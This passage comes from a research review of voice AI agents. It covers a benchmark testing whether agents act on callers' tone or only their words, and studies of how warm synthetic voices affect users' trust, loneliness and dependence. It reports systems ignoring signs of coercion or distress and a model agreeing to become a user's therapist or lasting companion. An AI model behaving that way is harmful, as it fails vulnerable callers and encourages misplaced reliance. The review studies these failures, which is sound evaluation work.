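Five runs are too few for precise comparisons. A system that never acted on the voice in five independent runs could still do so up to about half the time (the 95% interval for 0 out of 5 is 0% to 52%). Every run of a scenario also began with the same pair of clips, so the repeats don't show how a system would respond to other callers. The consistency across four systems makes the overall result unlikely to be a fluke, but three scenarios can't show how common the problem is.

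### VoxParity and the words-only null test

Ayllon and colleagues included calls of this kind, in which the words confirm an action but the tone signals fear or reluctance, in their broader benchmark. They concluded that some agents are "largely transcript-driven", but they had people rate the agents' replies and did not score their actions. Mangla scored actions in a benchmark called VoxParity, which he ran on 28 systems in September 2026.

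VoxParity has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and utilities. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes, and the correct tool call changes with it. For example, a caller tells a debt collector, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The agent should take the payment if the caller is calm, but start a hardship review if the caller is sobbing.

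About half the scenarios depend on emotional delivery. Others add a second voice coaching the caller, a child's voice placing a bet, or noise that hides the name of a drug. Mangla based most of the correct actions on written rules or established practice in each sector. Software compares the system's command with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match, partial credit for an acceptable alternative, and 0 for anything else.

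The average credit doesn't reveal whether a system used the sound, because the words alone sometimes lead to the right action. A cascade scored 0.34 on the 206 versions with an audible cue. Mangla therefore ran each system twice, on the audio and on an exact transcript, and did the same with the cascade. If *S* is a system's credit and *C* is the cascade's, the system's gain is

$$D = (S_{\text{audio}} - S_{\text{text}}) - (C_{\text{audio}} - C_{\text{text}})$$

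Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The first bracket is what a system gains from hearing a call instead of reading it. The second is the same change for a pipeline whose text model receives only a transcript. That change can be nonzero because noise over a drug's name, for instance, also alters the transcript. Subtracting it removes changes that don't depend on hearing the tone.

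Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.57 on the audio and about 0.33 on the transcripts. The cascade scored 0.34 and 0.33. So

$$D = (0.57 - 0.33) - (0.34 - 0.33) = 0.24 - 0.01 = 0.23$$

The 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.31. A system passes this "words-only null test" if its gain is still clearly above zero after a correction for the number of systems tested. Five of the 28 systems can't accept text input, so only 23 could be tested, and 11 of those passed. The table shows some of the results, with the share of scenarios in which each system got every version right.

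| System | Credit on audio | Gain (*D*) | Passed | Every version right |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.57 | 0.23 | yes | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 0.56 | 0.25 | yes | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live (realtime) | 0.47 | 0.15 | yes | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (realtime) | 0.40 | 0.07 | no | 8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (realtime) | 0.38 | 0.05 | no | 9% |
| Grok Voice (realtime) | 0.32 | 0.00 | no | 2% |
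| Voxtral Small | 0.23 | 0.11 | yes | 2% |
| Words-only cascade | 0.34 | | | 5% |

GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored higher than the cascade but didn't pass, because it did nearly as well when it read transcripts of the calls. Voxtral Small's results show that the test can also mislead. The model made a tool call in 65% of the audio calls but only 37% of the transcripts, so much of its gain with audio came from acting more often, regardless of how the caller sounded. It got every version right in only 2% of scenarios, a smaller share than the cascade, so a buyer should look at both columns.

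Only one of the seven eligible realtime systems passed, and it wasn't a new one. The gain was 0.08 lower for Gemini 3.8 Live than for Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live. Mangla couldn't include GPT‑Live, which leaves tool calls to a text model, or Gemini 4 Live, which came out two months after his tests.

Mangla treats only these pass-or-fail results as confirmatory. He chose his other analyses after seeing the data, so they suggest explanations more than they establish them. He also worked alone, so only his reading of each sector's rules decided which actions counted as correct. Of the 309 scored versions, 298 use the same synthetic voice. Gemini 3.7 Flash still beat the cascade by 0.30 on 34 versions that Mangla recorded himself, so its result isn't just a product of synthetic speech, but he is only one speaker and knew what he was testing.

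### What happens to the cues that systems hear

In a separate question about each clip, Mangla asked the systems to choose from a short list what was audible. He counted a cue as heard if the system chose correctly. The next table covers the four leading systems: Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Omni and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

| Call | Voice | Correct action | Systems that heard it | Systems that followed the words |
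|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Insurance claim for a flood at home | panicked | emergency response | 4 | 0 |
| Medical appointment for a tight chest | gasping | ambulance | 4 | 0 |
| Hotel guest asking for help with bags | frightened whisper | alert security discreetly | 4 | 2 |
| Debt repayment | sobbing | hardship review | 4 | 3 |
| Check-in call to an elderly person | slurred | welfare check | 4 | 4 |
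| Inhaler refill | breathless | refer to a clinician | 0 | 4 |

In the inhaler call the systems missed the cue, but in most of the other calls they identified it and differed in how they responded. Mangla divided the emotional cues into acute alarm, such as panic, gasping and whispered duress, and quiet states, such as resignation, confusion, slurring and sarcasm. When the leading systems heard acute alarm in a call that needed a protective response, they followed the words rather than the voice 6% of the time, compared with 52% when they heard a quiet state. They did no better on quiet states that the speech software had rendered strongly, so weak rendering doesn't explain the difference.

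The words might explain some of it. Water all over the house and a tight chest are worrying even in a transcript, while "I'm alright, dear" is not. The correct action is also more debatable for some quiet states. A sobbing debtor may want to pay and be done with it, and Mangla acknowledges that readers may dispute that case.

Volunteers who took the same calls in a browser game showed a similar but smaller contrast. They followed the words in 7% of the acute calls they answered and 26% of the quiet ones. On the same calls, the leading systems did so in 19% and 57%, whether or not they had heard the cue. This suggests that the quiet calls were harder for everyone, but especially for the systems.

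The comparison is uneven. The volunteers were told in the game that the caller's voice would show them the right move, but the systems were not. On the other hand, only the systems could read the company's policy when a scenario stated one. There were only about 20 volunteers, and one of them supplied 23% of the answers.

Mangla also estimated how much the leading systems would gain from better hearing and from better decisions. If *h* is the share of cues that a system hears, *r* is its success rate on those cues and *m* is its success rate on the cues it misses, then

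$$\text{credit} = hr + (1-h)m$$

Suppose a system hears 80 of 100 cues and acts correctly on 50 of those. It also acts correctly on 8 of the 20 it misses, so its credit is 0.58. If it heard all 100 cues but still acted correctly on only 62.5% of those it heard, its credit would rise to just 0.625. If it still heard only 80 but acted correctly on all of them, its credit would rise to 0.88.

If the four leading systems heard every cue, their credit would rise by an estimated 0.04. If they acted correctly on every cue they heard, it would rise by 0.28. Across all the systems whose hearing Mangla could measure, hearing every cue would add 0.13 and acting correctly on the cues they heard would add 0.22, so better hearing would help an ordinary system substantially. These estimates assume that a system that heard more would still make decisions in the same way.

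### Supplying a description and a rule

An agent might decide badly because it doesn't base its decision on a clear judgement of the voice, or because it fails to identify which action the caller's state requires. Mangla tested both possibilities on Gemini 3.7 Flash in the scenarios whose instructions omitted the relevant rule. He gave the model a written description of the voice, a rule in the form "normally do X; if the caller sounds Y, do Z", or both.

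| Added to the prompt | Emotional calls | Calls with other cues | Neutral calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Rule | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Description | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Rule and description | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Together, the two additions more than doubled the credit on emotional calls and nearly doubled it on neutral calls, where there was no emotion to notice. So besides its trouble with voices, the system often couldn't determine the action the company wanted in an ordinary call unless it was given a rule.

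No real phone service could expect gains this large. Mangla took the descriptions from the instructions he had given the speech software, such as a voice "close to tears", so they always matched the emotion he intended. A language model wrote the rules from his notes on each scenario, which described the intended response. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to write its own description before acting, its credit rose by only 0.03. Its descriptions tended to understate the emotion, and one described sobbing as "stressed and weary". Telling it to attend to the voice added 0.05 but had no clear effect on two other systems. The attend instruction had similarly done little for the dispatcher.

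*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) got a much better result from a model's own judgement. It simulated customers who wanted help choosing something, such as a flight, and had three needs they didn't mention at first. If the assistant recommended a night flight to someone who preferred to travel by day, the customer might say only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. An assistant that noticed the hesitation could ask what was wrong before booking.

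Given only the transcript, two older open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, found the best option in 14.3% of conversations. Adding the audio raised this to 15.1%. Liu and colleagues then had the models first write down whether the customer sounded satisfied with the recommendation. Success rose to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% reached when the researchers told the models whether the customer was satisfied. Qwen2.5-Omni could already detect the difference, since it told satisfied customers from unsatisfied ones 85% of the time in a separate test.

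Writing something down probably helped so much more here because of the form of the question. Mangla asked for a general description of the caller, which Gemini could water down. Liu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question whose answer almost settles what to do next, because an assistant should keep asking if the customer isn't satisfied. A developer could do the same by having a bank's agent answer "Might this customer be under pressure?" before it can approve a transfer. But reading the tone correctly was only part of the task, since the models failed in about 60% of conversations even when they had the correct answer.

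Training may make the extra question unnecessary. *ParaBridge* (2026) starts with a model that responds better to vocal cues when prompted to consider them, and trains it to produce the same responses without that prompt. On a test of whether replies took account of safety-related cues in the audio, the model's score rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, compared with 29.0% for the prompt alone. Its scores for perceiving vocal cues hardly changed, so the training seems to have improved how the model used cues it could already detect. However, the test measured conversational replies, not tool calls.

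### How well the systems really hear

The case for blaming decisions depends on the claim that the systems hear well. By Mangla's measure, the four leading systems recognised 77% of cues after a correction for guessing, and the volunteers 79%. But when Debaupte and colleagues asked systems to choose among seven emotions, the best got 44.3% right. A simple correction for guessing lowers that to 35%:

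$$\frac{0.443 - 0.143}{1 - 0.143} = 0.35$$

The number of options clearly doesn't account for the whole gap, although the two corrections aren't identical. The tests also used different systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 44.3%, is older than the two Gemini models among the top scorers in Mangla's test.

The cues differed too. Mangla's figure includes children's voices, second speakers and background noises, which may be easier to identify than disgust or surprise. His questions offered a few answers written for that call, while Debaupte and colleagues offered the same seven emotions for every clip. Someone who can tell a slurred voice from a normal one might still struggle to choose between fear, sadness and surprise.

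The way Mangla selected his clips may also have helped the systems. No person had rated 247 of the 309 scored versions, so their selection depended on the Gemini judge that agreed with people on only a third of clips. Whenever the two disagreed, the judge had rejected a clip that people accepted. It is therefore more likely to have excluded clips that people understand and machines don't than to have let in clips that people would find unclear.

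On the 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, the leading systems recognised 35% after correction and the volunteers recognised 75%. The 35% figure may understate the systems' ability, because the Gemini judge had rejected about two thirds of those clips, which makes them unusually hard for machines. The systems' true recognition rate for cues that people can hear is probably between 35% and 77%.

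A system's performance can depend on how the question is asked. GPT-Realtime-2 did well on yes-or-no questions about emotion. But when Bartelds and colleagues played it recordings of older adults reading a child's lines and asked it to estimate the speaker's age, it gave a child's age in all 40 runs. It also justified wrong guesses about accents with features that weren't in the recording. A yes-or-no question tells the system which cue to look for, which callers don't do in a real call.

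Models have more trouble with milder emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models in November, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two of Mangla's four leaders, on whether a voice was neutral or frustrated. When the words were neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice "frustrated" in more than 3.1% of clips. By contrast, seven of the eight detected acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips.

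People also found the frustration hard to hear. Ten listeners judged 65.3% of excerpts correctly, and every model scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts, where guessing would score 50%. Luo and colleagues had asked the speech software for a "strongly frustrated and impatient" voice, but it produced a subtle one. So the near-human hearing in VoxParity may apply only to strongly expressed cues, and many real callers are more restrained.

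The study's title says that the models hear frustration, which overstates the findings. Luo and colleagues found traces of it inside the two open models they could examine, and the other models reported frustration more readily when the words also expressed it. But if a model almost never reports the frustration when asked, a phone service has nothing to act on.

*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of real callers. It examines eye patients' follow-up calls with an automated clinical agent made by Ufonia, where most of the researchers work. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. Two patients' answers were both transcribed as "Some of the time", but only one sounded frustrated.

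The annotators found 39 one-word turns that sounded frustrated in 30 calls. None of the five models identified more than four of these from the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 from the audio when prompted to listen to the delivery, but only four with a general prompt. This supports Language Log's view that models often don't register an emotion unless asked about it.

Audio helped less across all 714 turns. The two Gemini 2.5 models were only 3 percentage points more accurate with audio than with transcripts, a difference that could have been due to chance. So audio must have led to more mistakes elsewhere. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did 3.5 points worse with audio. Michael and colleagues chose calls that were likely to contain frustration, and a single annotator labelled 24 of the 30, so the exact figures could change with a broader sample. They also tested only whether models recognised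 frustration, not whether an agent would act on it.

### When following the words is right

A defender of these systems could say that following explicit words is a sensible default, because adults are entitled to have their instructions carried out even when they are upset. A grieving customer who asks to close an account should be able to close it, and an agent that second-guessed every caller with a shaky voice would be slow and patronising. Some consumer rules support this view. Mangla notes that in some of his cancellation scenarios, the agent has a legal duty to do what the caller literally asks.

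The objection is strongest when the words already contain what the agent needs to know. In *Hear2Act*, telling text models whether the customer was satisfied raised their success by 36.8 percentage points when the customer only sounded hesitant, compared with 6.3 points when the customer stated the problem. When frustrated users asked maths and science questions in Luo and colleagues' study, the right answer didn't depend on their tone of voice. Luo and colleagues still distinguish a model that notices the frustration and answers correctly from one that never notices it. Only the first has shown that the user's mood doesn't affect its work.

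Following the words is much harder to defend when the voice casts doubt on them. A customer who is being coerced will say whatever the person beside them wants the bank to hear. The sarcastic volunteer who says "Sign me up" in a mocking voice doesn't mean yes, so a recruiter who enrols that person has misunderstood the instruction. Half of the 28 systems in VoxParity never chose the correct action for a sarcastic caller.

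An agent can also ask the caller a question rather than obey or overrule them. In the VoxParity calls that needed a protective response, the systems asked a clarifying question only 13% of the time and took the routine action suggested by the caller's words 37% of the time. Bartelds and colleagues' dispatcher could have stayed on the line without disputing anything the caller said.

More caution could still mean more needless interventions. Mangla's volunteers wrongly carried out the routine request on 18% of the calls that needed protection, far less often than the systems did. But they over-reacted on 21% of the ordinary calls, compared with 12% for the systems. Better use of the voice doesn't seem to require that trade-off, though. When systems received audio instead of a transcript, they wrongly carried out the routine request 12 percentage points less often without over-reacting more.

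## How an expressive voice affects the people who talk to it

A caller can't tell from a soothing reply whether a voice agent detected their crying or only received a transcript. When someone in tears says "My dad died on Sunday", a cascade can reply gently from the words alone, and the caller may assume that it detected the crying. If they then ask about the will, the gentle voice may make a wrong answer easier to believe.

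Perceived empathy is how well callers feel the system has understood them. Trust in its judgement is how much they rely on its answers. Accuracy is how often it identifies their emotions correctly. A system that spoke tenderly to everyone could make bereaved callers feel understood without detecting any emotion.

A model can also adapt to a speaker's tone better than other models do without having the most sympathetic voice. In *EchoMind* (2025), people rated the spoken replies of several speech models. GPT-4o Audio scored highest (3.50) for changing its reply when the vocal cues changed and the words didn't. But the raters criticised its long, formal answers and formal-sounding voice, and they associated the softer, warmer voices of other models with more empathy.

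### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested the effects of an engaging voice in a randomised trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third of the groups had text only, a third had a voice with a professional, emotionally distant personality, and a third had a voice with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's default.

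The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

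*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

OpenAI's report is more favourable to voice. After controlling for how long people used ChatGPT, it found that both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. But heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than comparable text users.

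Controlling for time spent may explain why the two accounts differ. Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice, but they chose how long to chat, and the voice may have influenced that choice. If it did, controlling for time can mislead. Suppose half the people in each group become lonelier during the month, by 0.2 points, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. In the text group, only these people chat for ten minutes a day. In the voice group everyone does, because the voice is fun. Among people who chat for ten minutes a day, loneliness rises by an average of 0.2 points with text and 0.1 with voice, so the voice seems protective. But the average rise across each whole group is 0.1 points, so the voice has made no difference. Comparing the whole groups is safer, which favours Fang and colleagues' result.

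The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has a similar weakness, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. The heaviest users lost contact with other people and became more dependent on the chatbot, but a person whose friends had moved away might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The largest group among the top tenth of users had the engaging voice and no set topic. An engaging voice may encourage some people to talk for longer, but the trial doesn't establish that this harms them.

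Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the beginning, but they also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without it.

Other features of the trial could have hidden an effect. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who disliked their version may have been more likely to leave. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. People in the voice groups could also type.

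The trial also didn't isolate tone, because the two voices followed different instructions about personality, which can change the words as well as the delivery. OpenAI's software searched the conversations for emotional cues, such as expressions of affection. It found more cues in the engaging voice's replies than in the neutral voice's, but didn't find the same difference between their users. It found the most in the text version's replies.

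*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-realtime. At one point in each test conversation, the user asked the model to be a lasting presence in their life or to take over a role such as a therapist's. The model accepted in 58% of audio replies and 63% of text replies. Its speech at that point was shorter, faster, lower-pitched and quieter, which the study counts as less warm. Listeners still noticed warmth in some phrases, especially in conversations about bereavement. Much of what sounds caring in a voice system may come from its words.

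### Pleasant conversations and lonely people

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a much larger experiment with 12,365 French adults. Half of them had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, and the other half, who didn't use a chatbot, carried on as normal. The chatbot users rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the other group rated theirs. But compared with that group, they also became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

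The French participants typed, so the result may not apply to voice. It does show that people can enjoy a conversation without benefiting from it. A developer who tested a warm voice by asking people whether they liked it could miss this kind of harm.

People may also feel supported by a chatbot without feeling that it knows them. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, first-year students texted daily with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks chatbots don't give people the sense that someone knows them.

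Results for older people may be different, because someone with few chances to meet people has less human contact to lose than a student does. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined. However, a decline during a programme is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomised groups.

### Tone that fits and tone that clashes

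To test whether a fitting tone makes people feel understood, researchers would have to keep the reply's words the same, vary whether its tone suits the user, and ask that user how the reply felt. Most experiments do only part of this.

*Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to emotion. In its evaluation, twenty outside observers heard a neutrally spoken question, read which emotion the user was supposed to feel, and rated replies from seven systems for emotional appropriateness. The instructions reserved high scores for replies that specifically acknowledged the feeling. This is a reasonable test of whether a system can produce a suitable reply once the emotion is known, but not of whether it could have detected the emotion or whether a user who really felt that way would have felt understood.

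Experiments with users have mostly found small or uncertain effects. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) compared empathetic and non-empathetic versions of a chatbot and of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The average scores for perceived empathy were 25.3 for the empathetic robot and 25.7 for the non-empathetic one, and 24.1 and 24.8 for the corresponding chatbots. Neither these scores nor the ratings of trust differed significantly.

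That study had only 30 participants. Even combining the robot and chatbot groups would have left about 15 people for each tone, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The study could have missed a smaller but still useful effect of an empathetic tone.

Matching the user's way of speaking hasn't reliably helped either. *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (2019) found no significant difference between people's impressions of a voice agent that matched their conversational style and one that didn't. Both versions sounded artificial, averaging 2.2 out of 5 for human-likeness, so the result may not hold for current voices.

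Broader research on matching is more positive. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review, describes studies that link trust and rapport with vocal entrainment, which means adjusting one's voice to sound more like the other person's. Software can do this by copying pitch and speed without recognising any emotion, so users might trust it more even though its understanding hasn't improved. Copying could also backfire, since a frightened caller probably doesn't want a dispatcher who sounds frightened.

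The evidence on disclosure comes from *A Robot That Listens* (2025), in which about 60 people talked to one of three versions of a robot. The first was a control, the second gave short listening responses chosen to suit the sentiment, and the third also used active listening. People's ratings of how well the robot listened differed significantly between versions, but the direct comparison of how much they disclosed found no significant differences.

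The median score for disclosing feelings rose slightly, from 1.44 with the control to 1.62 and then 1.76 with the most responsive robot. A test for a steady upward trend gave a *p*-value of 0.046 for feelings and 0.049 for information. Neither would remain significant after correcting for the three kinds of disclosure tested. People can apparently notice that a robot is a better listener without disclosing much more to it.

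Evidence about how people react when a voice's tone clashes with its words is mostly anecdotal. In one part of *EmojiVoice* (2025), people played a storytelling game with a robot while a language model chose an emoji to set the tone of each sentence. One player noticed that the robot laughed while describing a princess's worsening addiction. Another thought a devastated voice in a story about Piglet was much too sad, but enjoyed it as irony. The same laugh would probably be far more upsetting in a conversation about the user's own addiction.

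The players also cared more about the story than the voice. One enjoyed the game so much that they "didn't really consider the voice". Similarly, the 46 participants in *How Should Voice Assistants Deal With Users' Emotions?* (2022) recognised an avatar's three moods, but the emotion in their own voices changed little. The researchers measured that emotion with an automatic recogniser, which may have missed subtle changes.

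Together, these studies provide some evidence that people notice an unsuitable tone and may find it funny or jarring. They don't show how much a mismatch reduces comfort, disclosure or trust when someone is genuinely upset.

### When a machine names the wrong feeling

When a system names the emotion it hears, its reading is much more obvious to the caller. If it mistakes a calm caller for an upset one, the caller may overlook a slightly gentle voice but will certainly notice "You sound upset". This mistake could be common, since one of the realtime systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested usually labelled even a calm caller distressed.

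The closest evidence on how people react comes from smartwatches that estimate stress. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) describes earlier research in which readings that contradicted people's feelings caused confusion and mistrust, and led some to stop using the device. In its own fieldwork, people trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. Readings that were worse than they felt sometimes worried them, while better readings cheered some people up but made a few feel that the watch had dismissed their negative emotions.

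The direction of the error therefore matters. A voice agent might make a calm person wonder whether something is wrong by telling them they sound anxious, or hurt a grieving person more by telling them they sound fine. These are guesses based on a small study of a different device. People may forgive a number on a watch more easily than a spoken remark, or they may treat the remark as conversation and correct it.

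People who seek emotional support from chatbots also worry about being misunderstood. In the diaries and interviews in *Generative Confidants* (2026), the most common concern, which 13 participants raised, was replies that showed no understanding of their situation and gave misleading advice. Two systems misjudged the conversation in ways that didn't involve naming an emotion. A Character.ai bot began flirting with one person who was describing their worries, and another person triggered an OpenAI content warning by describing a traumatic childhood experience.

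*Feeling Machines* (2025), a review of emotional AI, concludes that this kind of trust is "easily broken and not easily restored". That may be too pessimistic, since *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* cites an experiment by Tsumura and Yamada in which trust was more likely to recover if an agent behaved empathetically after a failure. It isn't clear that this would work when the failure was itself a misplaced attempt at empathy.

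### The case that a warm voice invites too much trust

Critics argue that people treat a kind voice as a sign of competence. *Talking body* describes an experiment that partly supports this. A "smiling voice" increased people's trust in an artificial agent and sustained it even when they had evidence that the agent wasn't trustworthy. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which making robots more human-like had a medium-sized positive effect on trust.

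More trust is a problem if it leads people to accept more wrong answers, but it may help those who trust a good system too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when its information was incorrect, although 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. Some of those who trusted the chatbot checked its answers by asking the same chatbot again. The study concerns conversational warmth in general, so it doesn't show how much a warm voice would add to the effect of warm words.

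Voice can also make a system less accurate while making it sound more personal. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* tested gpt-realtime on 500 medical exam questions, given as both text and synthetic speech, and found it several percentage points less accurate with speech. A patient who trusted the spoken version more would be relying on worse answers. That model is now old, and the gap may be smaller in GPT‑Live or Gemini 4 Live.

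In the OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that giving people the engaging voice didn't significantly increase their dependence on the chatbot, which is a reason not to overstate the danger. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it were also more dependent on it, but that may be because of who those users are. The trial didn't test whether people believed wrong answers, which is the critics' most specific claim and the one with the best experimental support.

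### The case that warmth makes help easier to accept

Others argue that a caring voice can be useful even if the system processes only the words, which often contain enough information for a suitable response. A nervous person may find it easier to ask for help, and a patient may be more willing to follow advice that doesn't sound like an order.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the last point. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 talked to a small humanoid robot, which analysed their facial expressions and their words. The language model's analysis of the words matched people's own reports much better than the facial analysis did, because users tended to look serious while concentrating, even when they were enjoying themselves. The robot didn't analyse tone of voice, so the study can't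 show whether tone would have improved on the words.

There is less evidence that warmth changes what people do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared empathetic and less empathetic chatbots that coached people to exercise over six weeks. Users of the empathetic version tended to walk more, trust it more and find it more useful, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Eighteen people didn't finish, which made a real effect harder to detect. The researchers suggest that people may benefit from empathy without noticing it, but their data are also compatible with no benefit.

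In *A Robot That Listens*, listening behaviour improved people's impressions of the robot, so warmth may at least make a conversation more comfortable. That has some value for a person who would otherwise hang up, but it doesn't justify letting them believe the system has heard distress in their voice when it has received only text.

The two views are compatible, since the same voice could persuade a worried patient to describe a symptom and then to accept the wrong advice about it. The evidence that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers is currently somewhat stronger than the evidence that it leads people to act on good ones, but neither result comes from an experiment that changed only the voice.

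### An experiment on feeling heard

None of these experiments varied a system's voice and then asked users whether the system had noticed how they sounded. Questions about empathy are similar, but someone can call a reply empathetic because of its words. *A Preliminary Study on Realizing Human–Robot Mental Comforting Dialogue* does vary the voice, comparing a robot that sounds sad and then encouraging with the same robot speaking neutrally. However, its hypotheses concern empathy, encouragement and personality, not whether people think the robot has noticed their tone.

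A direct test could ask people to talk about something that had recently upset them. Researchers would randomly decide whether the language model received the audio or only a transcript, and separately whether it replied in a warm or a plain voice. Participants wouldn't know which version they had. Afterwards they would say whether the system had noticed how they sounded, or only what they had said. Suppose these shares thought it had noticed:

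| What the model received | Plain voice | Warm voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript only | 20% | 50% |
| Audio | 30% | 60% |

In these invented results, a warm voice raises the share of people who believe the system can hear their tone by 30 percentage points, even when the model has no access to it. Giving the model access raises the share by only 10 points. Most of the belief would then come from how the system spoke. If the figures in the top row were equal, critics would be wrong about this illusion. Detecting a difference as small as that between 50% and 60% would take about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,550 in all.

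To measure trust, the system would also give some right advice and some wrong advice. If *a*₍right₎ and *a*₍wrong₎ are the shares of each that people accept, their ability to tell the two apart is

$$D = a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}$$

If a warm voice raised acceptance of correct advice from 60% to 70% and of wrong advice from 30% to 40%, *D*, the difference between the two rates, would stay at 30 points. People would accept more advice of both kinds, as both sides predict. If only acceptance of correct advice rose, the defenders of warmth would have a much better case.

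The system's accuracy should be measured separately. Participants would privately report their emotion before hearing the reply, and the researchers would compare this report with the system's reading, which participants wouldn't see. Another group could hear replies in a tone chosen for a different participant. If this group felt as well understood as people who heard a tone chosen for them, then matching the tone to the person's feelings would matter less than having a pleasant voice.

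## How a conversational system should use an uncertain reading

A companion app asks a user how her day went, and she says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. She may be distressed, but she may also be tired, bored by the question or getting over a cold, and some people always speak with little intonation. Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that she is distressed. It can't get more evidence without saying something, so it has to choose a reply while the reading is still uncertain.

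### Five responses to "I'm fine"

The app could ignore her tone and change the subject. This does no harm if she is fine, but if she is distressed, she gets no help and may decide that there is no point in saying more.

The system could tell her "You are sad." This could be wrong, because she may not be distressed, or she may be frightened or ashamed instead. A wrong label could annoy her or make her doubt her own feelings, as stress readings from smartwatches sometimes do. Even a correct label may be unwelcome when she has just said she is fine, although it could be a relief if she finds it hard to raise the subject.

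An open question, such as "What was today like?", doesn't commit the app to a guess about how the user feels. Someone who is fine loses only a few seconds answering it, and someone who isn't can choose whether to talk about it.

The app could also change only its delivery, by speaking more slowly and dropping the jokes. The user probably wouldn't notice a wrong guess. But a gentler voice gives a distressed person no practical help, and it may lead her to think the app has understood more than it has. Developers have little research to guide these changes. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, note that researchers know far less about how chatbots should express emotion than about how to detect it.

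Finally, the app could hand her over to a person, which can help her more than any of the other responses. But someone has to be available, and a user who is only tired would find a stranger in a private conversation. Unwanted help can also do harm. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that automatic suicide-hotline messages appeared when they were only writing about their own life, and that the messages made them more distressed and angry. This is one person's account of a text chat, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but developers would be wrong to assume that false alarms are harmless.

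### A decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the user is distressed, *H* the harm that a response avoids if she is, and *C* the cost of the response if she isn't. Responding is better than ignoring her tone when

$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

The table applies this to the flat "I'm fine". The annoyance of an unnecessary question is one unit of harm, and distress that gets no response is 40 units. All the figures are invented.

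| Response | Cost if she is fine (*C*) | Harm avoided if she is distressed (*H*) | Harm that remains | Lowest probability that justifies it | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignore the tone | 0 | 0 | 40 | – | 0 |
| Soften the app's own voice | 0.1 | 1 | 39 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Ask an open question | 1 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 3.2 |
| Say "You are sad" | 6 | 10 | 30 | 38% | −2.8 |
| Hand over to a person | 15 | 30 | 10 | 33% | −6.0 |

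Asking the question is the best choice at a probability of 20%. Using a softer voice has a smaller downside, but it achieves so little that it is worthwhile only at a higher probability. The app can also ask the question in a softer voice.

Passing the threshold isn't enough to make a response the best one. Handing over beats doing nothing once the probability exceeds 33%, but it beats the question only when

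$$30p - 15(1-p) > 20p - (1-p)$$

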